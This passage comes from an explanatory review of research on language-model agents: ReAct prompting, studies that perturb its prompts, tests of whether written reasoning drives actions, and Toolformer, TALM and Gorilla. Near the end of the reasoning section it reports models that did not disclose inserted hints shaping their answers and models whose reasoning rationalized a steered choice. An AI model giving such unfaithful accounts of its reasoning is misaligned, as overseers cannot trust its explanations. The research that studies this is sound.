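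ReAct's advantage over actions-only prompts is too large and too consistent to be chance, but its exact size is less certain. Actions-only prompts succeeded in 45% of games overall, yet their figures for separate types of task range from 41% to 88% and average 64%. The figure for each type is apparently the best result from any of the six prompts on that type. Counted that way, ReAct averages 75%, so the benefit of adding thoughts shrinks from 26 points to 11. Each type has only about 22 games, and picking the best of six results on so few games inflates both averages. Still, some actions-only prompts evidently worked quite well on some types of task.

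The actions-only prompt that the paper prints for cleaning tasks mistakenly retains one thought, about putting a washed lettuce on the dining table. If the experiments used this version, the mistake would have helped the baseline, not ReAct.

### Comparison with Inner Monologue

Yao and colleagues tested whether thoughts might help just by repeating the goal. They rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld examples to resemble the prompts of Inner Monologue. The new thoughts appeared before almost every command, but they were limited to breaking down the overall goal or stating the current subgoal. They included no reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete, what came next, or where to find an object.

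With the best of these prompts, the agent completed 53% of the games, compared with 71% for the best ReAct prompt. The averages were 48% and 57%. In the game with the knife, the agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one, and put it on the countertop without cleaning it. It then kept repeating the command to put the knife down.

The experiment compares two kinds of thought, although Yao and colleagues present it as a comparison between internal reasoning and reactions to external feedback. Every version of the agent received the same feedback from the game, and the version modeled on Inner Monologue lacked that system's separate reports of whether an action had worked. Adding thoughts that restated the current subgoal raised the best score from 45% to 53%, and more varied thoughts raised it to 71%. On cleaning tasks, however, the agent averaged 59% with thoughts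 restricted to subgoals and only 39% with ReAct's varied ones, which Yao and colleagues do not explain.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the thoughts' content from that of their placement, because the restricted thoughts were both poorer in content and far more frequent. Other researchers later tested the two effects separately by altering ReAct's prompts.

### Shopping

In WebShop, the simulated online shop, ReAct used a single worked example and bought exactly the right item for 40.0% of the 500 test requests. With the thoughts removed from that example, the success rate was 30.1%. An agent trained to imitate 1,012 human shopping sessions had reached 29.1%, and another that was trained further with reinforcement learning on 10,587 requests had reached 28.7%. Expert human shoppers reached 59.6%.

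A gain of about ten points over 500 requests is well beyond what chance would produce, but with only one prompt, the result doesn't show how much depended on the choice of example. The average score, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, rose only from 62.3 to 66.6, so the thoughts seem to have turned many nearly correct purchases into exact matches. This fits the earlier finding that WebShop agents failed mainly at choosing what to buy.

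One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under 50 dollars. The actions-only agent clicked on the first result, a pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps for 85 dollars, and bought it without selecting any options, for a reward of 0.125. The ReAct agent first wrote down what was wrong with each of three results. It then opened the most promising one, found that it came in apple cinnamon and in packs of 16, selected both options and received the full reward. But in its last thought before selecting them, it mistakenly named the pack of six, so even a readable thought can be a poor guide to what the agent does next.

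### The headline gains

According to the paper's abstract, ReAct beats imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop. The WebShop figure is accurate. The actions-only prompt matched the trained agents there, so almost all of the gain comes from the thoughts.

The 34-point gain on ALFWorld is less reliable. It compares ReAct's best result, 71%, with the 37% of BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on about 100,000 expert runs for each type of task. The 37% is also the best of eight BUTLER runs, which makes the comparison fairer. But Yao and colleagues identified the best prompt by its score on the test games themselves, and someone writing a new prompt could not count on doing as well. The average ReAct prompt beat the same 37% by 20 points, and the worst beat it by 11. Eight of the 34 points don't depend on ReAct's thoughts,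 because PaLM reached 45% with actions alone, probably because the training text of such a large model already covered a lot about kitchens.

BUTLER was not the strongest trained agent either. Yao and colleagues note in a footnote that in 2021 Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-2, a far smaller model than PaLM, on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks. They left this agent out because it had learned all the types of task together, whereas they tested each type separately. This is a weak reason, because ReAct gave PaLM examples of the type of task it was about to attempt, while the GPT-2 agent had to handle every type with one model. The comparison shows that two worked examples per type of task did better than one extensively trained agent, which is still remarkable, but it does not show that prompting had overtaken training.

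ReAct gives stronger evidence that thoughts help a model act than that tools help it answer questions. Removing the thoughts lowered the success rate by about ten points in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by more in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. Adding Wikipedia access to a model that could already reason lowered accuracy by two points on HotpotQA and raised it by less than five on FEVER.

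### Results with GPT-3

Few outsiders could use PaLM in 2022, so Yao and colleagues also tried ReAct with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They concluded from two results in the paper's appendix that GPT-3 consistently does better than PaLM. GPT-3 scored 30.8% on 500 HotpotQA questions, against PaLM's 29.4%, and completed 78.4% of the ALFWorld games, against 70.9%.

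The project's code page, *ReAct Prompting*, lists all four tests. GPT-3 scored lower than the other model on the two that the appendix omits, with 54% against 62.2% on FEVER and 35.8% against 40% on WebShop. The page also puts GPT-3's HotpotQA score at 30.4%, slightly lower than in the paper. It says that the two models are better at different tasks, which is the fairer conclusion.

GPT-3's ALFWorld score of 78.4% is probably the most trustworthy of these results. Yao and colleagues used the prompts that had worked best for PaLM and did not search for better ones, so prompt selection contributed less to this score than to PaLM's. The result shows that the format works with a second model, but we can't tell whether the thoughts were responsible, because neither the appendix nor the code page includes GPT-3 results with the thoughts removed.

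### Reading and editing the thoughts

Yao and colleagues also argue that thoughts make an agent easier to understand and control, since a person can read why it did something and step in. In their example, an agent failed an ALFWorld game after acting on a thought that contained an invented statement. A person deleted the statement and added some hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. Editing two thoughts took much less work than typing dozens of commands.

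This is one example, with no success rate, and the person had to know where the run had gone wrong. It does fit the formal definition, though. If thoughts affect later actions only through the context, editing the context should change what the agent does, and in this example it did.

### The loop in current agents

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes ReAct's loop of thought, action and observation as the dominant scaffold for most contemporary agents. The main change since ReAct is that companies now train their models to reason between tool calls, whereas PaLM copied the pattern from a few worked examples.

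OpenAI (2025) announced in April that o3 and o4-mini had learned, through reinforcement learning, to reason about when and how to use tools. Its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* advises developers not to prompt these models to plan more before each call, because they already plan and extra reasoning may make the results worse. ReAct's method with PaLM had consisted entirely of putting such reasoning into the prompt.

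*Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, part of Anthropic's current documentation for its Claude models, includes an example that closely resembles a ReAct trace. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at 50 dollars each and how it compares with the monthly average. The model thinks that it should multiply first and calls a calculator, which returns 7,500. It then thinks that it needs the average and queries a database, which returns 5,200. It thinks once more before answering that the revenue is 44% above average. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking and contrasts it with a version in which the model thinks only once, before making both calls.

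According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, newer Claude models interleave thinking automatically and decide whether a request needs thinking and how much. PaLM had an early form of this in the household game, where it could choose when to think. Anthropic has also described a "think" tool that makes a thought an action, as in ReAct's A ∪ L. The model can call it in the middle of a long task to check whether it has the information it needs.

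The scaffold still has to put each thought back into the context. Anthropic requires developers to return the model's complete, unmodified thinking with every tool result, and warns that the model loses its reasoning if they leave it out. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini with their reasoning kept between tool calls, and recommends that developers keep it too.

Outsiders can no longer read the thoughts in full. OpenAI does not return the text of its models' reasoning to developers, even when it carries that reasoning from one call to the next. Anthropic returns at most a summary. Developers must also send Claude's thinking back unmodified, so they cannot repair a run by rewriting a mistaken thought, the way Yao and colleagues did in the household game.

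## Tests that changed ReAct's prompts

ReAct's ALFWorld prompts contained two solved games of the same type as the game to be played. An agent could succeed by reasoning about the household, or by copying the solved games with the names changed. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tried to determine which by changing only the solved games in the prompts, keeping ReAct's code and the games to be played. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds a baseline without thoughts and a second environment. Google had retired PaLM by then, so they used three OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

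### The altered examples

In one of the original examples, the agent has to put an apple on a side table. It lists the likely places, searches them one by one, finds the apple in the garbage can and carries it to the side table, with thoughts at the turning points. Verma and colleagues changed such examples in these ways, among others:

| Change | What the apple example then contains |
|---|---|
| All thoughts at the start | One long opening thought, including "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it" |
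| The same, without names | "Once I find the object, next I need to take it" |
| Placebo thoughts | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" in place of every thought |
| Reversed sentences | "Next, I need to take the apple. Now I find an apple (3)" |
| Failed commands | An attempt to put down the apple before picking it up, with the reply "Nothing happens" |
| Explained failures | The same attempt, then "Nothing happens because I do not have apple 3" |
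| Synonyms | "go to refrigerator 1" instead of "go to fridge 1" |
| Wasted moves | A second tour of places the agent has already searched |
| Shortest route | A direct walk to the garbage can |

They also swapped in examples from other types of task, so an agent that had to clean something might see two solved games about cooling. The game itself always kept its normal wording.

The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 unseen games. To save money, GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60, ten of each type. The success rates, in per cent, were:

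| Worked examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| The same, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reversed sentences | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Explained failures | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
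| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Wasted moves | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest route | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One example of each task type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of two from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

### Where the thoughts stand and what they contain

Moving every thought to the start raised the scores of the three GPT models by 17 to 20 points. It lowered Claude Opus's score by less than seven points, or four games out of 60. On this evidence, agents do not need to alternate thoughts with actions to do well in ALFWorld, which undercuts ReAct's central idea. It is not evidence against written reasoning, because an agent that imitates these examples still writes a plan before it acts, and the plan stays in its context. ALFWorld also suits plans made in advance, since nothing in the house moves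 unless the agent moves it.

Verma and colleagues also concluded that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but their figures support this less well. Placebo thoughts made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and may have helped GPT-4, but they cut Claude Opus from 34 games to 18, a drop too large to put down to chance. GPT-4's 13-point gain is much less certain, because with only 60 games, a score near 23% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

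Reversing the sentences in the thoughts had little effect, which Verma and colleagues took as a sign that the models don't use the thoughts. But the reversed thoughts contain the same information, so a model that did use them could have performed equally well.

The good results with failed commands are also hard to interpret. Verma and colleagues describe this change as adding mistakes to the examples, but the prompt they print for it contains no thoughts. GPT-4's rise from 23.3% to 50% may therefore have come from removing the thoughts rather than adding mistakes.

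### Examples from a different task

When both examples came from another type of task (the last row of the table), no model completed more than 6.6% of its games. Verma and colleagues concluded that the models succeed by retrieving and imitating a similar solved task, and that this accounts for most of ReAct's apparent reasoning.

Part of the collapse occurred simply because the prompt did not list the permitted commands, so the agent could learn their exact wording only from the examples. An agent given two examples of putting things away and then told to heat a potato had never seen the command for heating. Five of the six pairings left out a command that the game required.

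Two smaller checks avoid this problem. In one, GPT-3.5-Instruct was given examples of putting away one object and then had to put away two, which takes the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, it was given examples of heating food, which include every command needed for its actual task of putting an object away. Its success rate fell from 18% to zero. There are only about two dozen games of each type, but these results are the paper's best evidence that the model was following a script.

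Some models needed only one example of the right type. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus did as well as before when the other example came from a different task, but GPT-3.5-Instruct did much worse. A prompt with one example of each of the six types, with the relevant one last, also worked about as well as the original for the three models that could fit it in their context windows. Someone could write such a prompt for a known set of tasks, but this approach is little help when the tasks are not known in advance.

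The dependence on examples from the same task is not unique to ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with examples from another task even when all the thoughts came at the start.

The synonym test is the weakest of the set because its substitutions damaged the examples. A rule that replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" also turned "open" into "oballpointpen", so one printed command reads "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". Potatoes similarly became "saucepanatoes". An agent that copied the damaged command could not open the refrigerator. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5-Instruct scored about the same as before, so at least one model could handle both the synonyms and the damage.

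### The baseline without thoughts

The 2024 paper did not test examples with the thoughts removed, which was the comparison ReAct's original claim was based on. The journal version adds this test, along with results for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Placebo thoughts | All thoughts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 30 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 41 | 61.9 |
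| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 30 | 50 |

ReAct's thoughts helped two models and hurt two others. GPT-4 succeeded in 26 fewer of the 60 games with the thoughts than without them, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported that the thoughts helped PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues reasonably conclude that ReAct's benefit does not carry over to every newer model.

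Their figures also contain evidence that reasoning helps, though they do not stress it. The two GPT-3.5 models scored 12 and 18 points higher with a plan at the start than with no thoughts, while placebo thoughts gave them no such benefit. The plan and placebo prompts differ in where the thoughts appear as well as in what they contain, so the comparison is not clean, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that content is irrelevant.

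Some of these scores probably measure how well a model follows the required format. Claude models scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to output one bare command at a time, and the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it kept adding justifications to its commands, and the game could not read the result. After GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a thought, its next command was invalid about 80% of the time. If writing thoughts makes a chat model more likely to produce conversational prose, it could lower the model's score without making its plans worse.

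GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score rose from 44.7% to 50.7% between the two versions of the paper, without explanation. The confidence intervals in the journal version are as wide as 100 games would give, but the models played either 60 or 134, so the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus are too narrow.

Bhambri and colleagues also tried WebShop, where every model scored below 10% with every prompt. ReAct had reached 40% there with PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their random sample of requests made the tasks less similar to the examples. But the original prompt used the same single example for every request, so the similarity was already low. ReAct had also done nearly as well with GPT-3, so an unnoticed difference in the set-up is a more likely explanation. With scores this low, the WebShop results provide almost no evidence about the role of thoughts.

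### A game that a fixed routine can solve

Later work on ALFWorld explains why imitation could work so well. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a short program that uses no language model. The program visits places in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object tends to be in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean, put away. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps.

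Two solved games of the right type contain almost exactly this routine. A model can copy it and fill in the new names with very little reasoning, but without the examples it has to work out the routine itself. Verma and colleagues' explanation is therefore plausible for ALFWorld. For the same reason, it does not extend easily to tasks that no fixed routine can solve, and their experiments did not include a usable test of such tasks.

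### Training in place of examples

By 2026 researchers usually trained ALFWorld agents with reinforcement learning instead of showing them solved games. The prompt template in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contains instructions, recent steps and the currently permitted commands, but no worked examples. Trained agents also do better. In *TAPO* (2026), a model with just 1.5 billion parameters completed 72.8% of ALFWorld games and 56.8% of WebShop purchases after standard reinforcement learning, well above the rates for ReAct-style prompting.

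Agents in this line of work largely no longer depend on examples in the prompt, but they may well still depend on familiar tasks, because they train on the same six types of task used in the test. High scores on the unseen games therefore don't show whether a trained agent would handle a different type of chore any better than GPT-3.5-Instruct did.

Chen and Chen found signs that trained agents rely heavily on routine. Their best agent, a seven-billion-parameter model, completed 18.7% of games before training and 91.8% after. It still completed 74.6% when they blanked out every observation, partly because the list of permitted commands shows which objects are present. When they made commands fail silently, it repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. A false hint about where to look lowered its score by 27 points. Chen and Chen note that the agent had never encountered silent failures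 in training, so lack of practice could explain some of this.

*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) describes agents trained on ALFWorld and WebShop with written reasoning switched off. One reason is that training can reward bad reasoning that happens to precede a good final result. Another is time, since training took about two days instead of seven. According to the paper, many household actions also need no lengthy deliberation.

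### Whether reasoning drives the actions of newer models

Some models reason at length before they act, and researchers can now directly test how that reasoning affects the model's actions by replacing it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) did this in *Computation, Not Memory* with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In their task, the agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. A background process occasionally switches a file's lock and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

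Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning before each command, the figure was about 2%, even when the scaffold deleted all earlier reasoning from the prompt. Keeping the earlier reasoning made little further difference in these short tasks, though it helped in longer ones. This is nearly the opposite of the ALFWorld result on moving thoughts to the start, probably because the locks in the file tasks change without the agent's knowledge, so its old conclusions go out of date.

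Mouseli and Moayedi also ran, in effect, a better placebo test. On a fixed set of 400 saved situations, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with no reasoning, 47% with a row of dots as long as its usual reasoning, and 6% with its own reasoning. An accurate table of which files were locked lowered the figure only to 32%.

The next test swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. With the original reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the history in which that file was unlocked, it moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, even though other evidence in the prompt showed that the file was locked. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, except that swapping the reasoning made little difference when the lock had changed since the start.

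*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small maze. The researchers inserted part of the reasoning from another decision and forced an immediate choice. The model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged to the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its own original move. But the model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the later text may have had no effect on the choice.

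There is also evidence that some decisions come before the reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. The probe used the models' activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe could separate the cases that would end in a tool call from those that would not. It scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

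They next pushed the activations toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, and the reasoning often rationalized the new choice. One model had correctly declined a request to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. After the push, its reasoning ended in a decision to set the volume to 100.

The reasoning may still have affected the decision to call a tool. Whether a tool is needed is often obvious from the request, so an early prediction can be right even if the reasoning matters. The researchers also kept pushing the model while it reasoned, so the altered reasoning may have caused part of the effect. In the model that could run with or without reasoning, the push toward a tool call worked about twice as often with reasoning.

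The timing of a model's decision also depends on the task. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports probes on a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation. The probes scored 0.66 before the model's reasoning, barely better than a classifier that saw only the text, and 0.98 after it, so the decision seems to have formed while the model was writing its reasoning.

For these newer models, the evidence that written reasoning can change an action is good, and much better than any available for PaLM, but it comes mostly from small open models and artificial tasks. Models also do not always report the thoughts that affect their actions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models and changed their answers. When asked to explain the change, the models did not mention the inserted text in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme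 hints.

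## Training experiments: Toolformer and other models taught to call tools

ReAct has to show the model how to use its tools in the prompt for every task. Fine-tuning can build the skill into the model instead, but it requires examples of good tool calls, which people had recorded by hand for WebGPT. Starting in May 2022, several research groups had language models write the examples. This was cheap, but many of the resulting calls were useless, so each group needed an automatic way to pick out the good ones.

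### TALM

In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) at Google kept the tool calls that led to a right answer. They trained T5, an earlier Google model, in sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. When asked how hot it will get in New York, the model writes a weather query followed by a marker. The scaffold recognises the marker, looks up the forecast and adds it to the text. The model then writes its answer.

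Training began with a small set of example tool calls: 150 for Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and about 2,000 for MathQA, a set of maths word problems. After fine-tuning on these, the model made up to 600 attempts at each training question, choosing its words partly at random. Calls that led to a right answer joined the examples for the next round, and scores rose from round to round. Parisi and colleagues point out that this is a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

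On Natural Questions, the smallest model with a search tool outperformed the largest model without one. The search was unusually easy, though, because its index held only the Wikipedia passages that contain the answers to the dataset's questions. Each task also had only one tool, and every training example included a call to it, so the model never had to decide whether to use a tool or which one to use.

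### How Toolformer made its training data

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in February 2023, learns tool use from ordinary web pages, so it does not need questions with known answers. A call counts as good if its result helps the model predict the next few words of the page. The researchers started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a program that translates into English, and a separate language model that answers factual questions.

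*Toolformer* sets out the procedure for each tool:

1. The researchers prompt GPT-J with a few short texts in which a person has inserted calls to the tool, followed by a passage from a web page.
2. For every position i in the passage, the scaffold reads off the probability pᵢ that GPT-J would start a call there. It keeps up to five positions where pᵢ is above 0.05, and GPT-J writes up to five calls for each.
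3. The scaffold executes all of these calls.
4. The scaffold discards every call whose result does not make the following text sufficiently easier to predict.
5. The scaffold inserts the remaining calls and their results into the original passages, and the researchers fine-tune GPT-J on them.

The fourth step uses a loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts a text. For a passage with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss from position i onwards is

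Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed from j = i to n

where z is any extra text that the model sees before the passage. The weights w are proportional to 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to help almost immediately. For a call c with result r, the scaffold compares two quantities:

L⁺ = Lᵢ(c with r)

L⁻ = the smaller of Lᵢ(nothing) and Lᵢ(c without r)

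Toolformer kept the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. The threshold τ was 1 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced fewer usable calls.

One web page gives the approximate length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, GPT-J proposed asking the question-answering model how long the Nile is, and the reply was "6,853 km". With invented probabilities for the next five tokens, the calculation could look like this:

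| Next token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| , | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 853 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.95 |
| kilometres | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| , | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Loss** | | 2.20 | 2.12 | 0.26 |

L⁻ is the smaller of the first two losses, 2.12, and L⁺ is 0.26. Their difference, 1.86, is above the threshold, so the call stays in the training data. The real call scored 2.08.

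The comparison with a call that lacks its result tests whether the result helps prediction beyond what the call's wording already reveals. GPT-J proposes calls with the whole passage in its prompt, including the words that come after the call, so it could write a question that contains the answer, such as whether the Nile is 6,853 kilometres long. That question would make the number easy to predict even if the tool returned nothing.

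The filter mostly works as intended, judging by the examples in the paper. For a passage mentioning "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J generated a call to divide 85 by 23, a meaningless calculation that scored −0.02. The filter also makes mistakes. A calendar call that returned a date in April, just before the words "Easter Egg Hunt", scored only 0.33, although the researchers considered it useful. A pointless search for "Fast train success", which returned an article about a song, scored 0.92 and narrowly missed the threshold.

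Toolformer's method of building training data is also wasteful. It processed more than a million documents, but the final data contained only 3,680 passages with calculator calls and about 61,000 with Wikipedia searches. Calculator calls were rare because few web pages contain a calculation followed immediately by its answer.

The passages are unchanged apart from the inserted calls, so fine-tuning on them should not damage the model's general ability to write. GPT-J predicted ordinary text as well after fine-tuning on these passages as it did after fine-tuning on similar web text without calls.

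After training, the model writes text as usual until it produces an arrow, which marks the end of a tool call and the place for its result. The scaffold then pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

### What the tools added

The researchers tested Toolformer without worked examples in the prompt. Their most useful baseline is Toolformer with tool calls disabled, because it separates the effect of using tools from the effect of the extra training. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

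| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (maths word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

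The maths results are the best evidence that the model learned something about using tools. To use a calculator on a word problem, Toolformer had to extract the right numbers and combine them in the right order, which had been difficult for a model of similar size in the MRKL experiments. It called the calculator for 97.9% of the maths problems. It still got about 60% of ASDiv wrong, presumably mostly because it wrote the wrong expressions, since the calculator's only errors come from rounding. Training on calculator calls also seems to have improved the model's own arithmetic, because its ASDiv score was almost twice GPT-J's even with calls disabled.

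The comparison with GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, is less impressive than it looks because GPT-3 received no worked examples and no prompt to reason first. Wei and colleagues had shown a year earlier how much written reasoning helps with such problems. The scoring also took the first number in the output, or the first one after an equals sign, which could penalise a model for showing its working.

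On the fact-completion tests, Toolformer passed the problem to the question-answering model in 98.1% of cases. That model had been fine-tuned to answer questions and looks up documents before it answers, so Toolformer's 53.5% on T-REx is largely the other model's score. Toolformer's own skill was in turning an unfinished sentence into a question and copying the answer into place. The result doesn't show that a small model stored more facts than GPT-3.

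The researchers switched off Toolformer's question-answering tool for the question-answering tests because it would have made them trivial. Toolformer then used Wikipedia search for 99.3% of questions and scored well below GPT-3. On TriviaQA, searching added only two points. The search engine often returned irrelevant pages, and Toolformer could not reword a query or look further down the results. ReAct could do both, although its search tool was no better.

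The translator was the least helpful of Toolformer's tools. In one test, the model was given a paragraph in English and a question about it written in one of six other languages. Access to the translator raised Toolformer's score by less than two points in every language. In German, Chinese and Arabic it still scored lower than plain GPT-J, mainly because fine-tuning had made it worse at some languages.

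### Whether the model chose when to call

The paper's central claim is that Toolformer decides for itself when to use a tool, and van Duijn and colleagues still describe it this way in their 2026 textbook. But the Toolformer researchers adjusted that decision by hand, making the model start a call whenever the marker that opens one was among its ten most probable next tokens. Normally, a model would start a call only when the marker was the most probable.

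Under the normal rule, Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx statements and scored 47.8%. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it called a tool for 8.5% and scored 19.3%, barely more than with calls disabled. The altered rule raised the call rate on T-REx to 98.1% and the score to 53.5%. On WebQuestions, it raised them to 100% and 26.3%.

The model showed some judgement in choosing when to call a tool. It was right on 44.3% of the T-REx statements it chose to complete without one, compared with 34.9% of all the statements when calls were disabled. This suggests that it tended to call tools for statements it would otherwise have got wrong. Under the altered rule, the model lost this selectivity but scored higher, and in the main results it called a tool almost every time.

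The researchers also limited Toolformer to one call per input, so that it wouldn't keep calling tools forever. This ruled out solutions that need more than one call. For example, to say which team a footballer plays for now, the model should first get the date from the calendar and then ask about that year. On a test of such facts, it used the calendar for 0.2% of questions. Even without the limit, it would have struggled to learn the sequence, because the researchers generated the training calls for each tool separately and never fed one tool's result into another.

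Toolformer learned to make single calls, and the experiments contain no evidence of planning. It is hardly an agent, since it never chooses a second action based on the result of the first. Whether it called a tool was also sensitive to the exact wording of the input, and the model did not account for how much computation a call required.

The researchers repeated the training on four smaller models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. Below about 775 million parameters, tools made little difference, except for Wikipedia search, which seems to have been easier to use. This is not a general minimum size for tool use, since TALM's smallest model, with 220 million parameters, gained from a tool on both of its tasks after fine-tuning on the task itself.

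### Gorilla and the problem of too many tools

Toolformer needed a separate set of training calls for each of its five tools, but a programmer may have to choose among thousands of APIs (application programming interfaces), the commands through which one program uses another. In May 2023, Patil, Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley and Microsoft took up this problem in *Gorilla*. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to write 1,645 different calls, each of which loads a machine-learning model from one of three public collections.

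GPT-4 wrote the training data. It used the documentation for each call to make up ten requests that the call would satisfy, such as converting recorded speech to text. The requests did not name the call. People wrote only 18 examples for GPT-4 to imitate.

To score an answer, a program parses the generated code into a syntax tree, which represents the function and its arguments as branches. It then checks whether this tree matches part of the tree for the reference call, ignoring optional arguments. It does not run the code. A call that matches nothing in the database counts as a hallucination, meaning that the model has invented a tool. The percentages of correct calls were:

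| Model and documentation | TorchHub | HuggingFace | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla, none | 59.1 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4, none | 38.7 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5, none | 48.4 | 16.8 | 41.8 |
| Gorilla, page found by keyword search | 40.3 | 17.0 | 41.9 |
| Gorilla, correct page | 67.2 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-3.5, correct page | 66.3 | 89.7 | 95.0 |

Without documentation, Gorilla scored far higher than GPT-4, and its lead was larger than the HuggingFace column shows, because the other models there only had to name the right type of task. But Patil and colleagues made their test set by holding back some of the request-and-call pairs. Since each call had ten requests, Gorilla had probably seen most of the tested calls in training, paired with different requests. The general models had to guess which catalogue entry was the expected answer. More than 40 models could fit a request to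 classify images, and choosing a different suitable one could count as an error.

GPT-3.5 had no fine-tuning for calling APIs, but it did about as well as Gorilla when it was given the correct page of documentation. So most of Gorilla's advantage came from knowing the API catalogue rather than from writing calls better.

Finding the right page was the harder problem. The rows with documentation come from a second version of Gorilla, which Patil and colleagues trained with the correct page in every prompt. When an ordinary keyword search supplied the page, this version's HuggingFace score fell from 91.3% to 17.0%. With no page, it scored zero on all three collections. It did learn to follow the documentation it was given. In a printed example, the researchers changed the documentation to recommend a newer model, and Gorilla's call changed to match, but they give no success rate for such changes.

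Gorilla's test is also simple in that every request needs one tool and one call, as noted in *SEAL* (2024), which examines benchmarks of this kind.

### ToolLLM and sequences of calls

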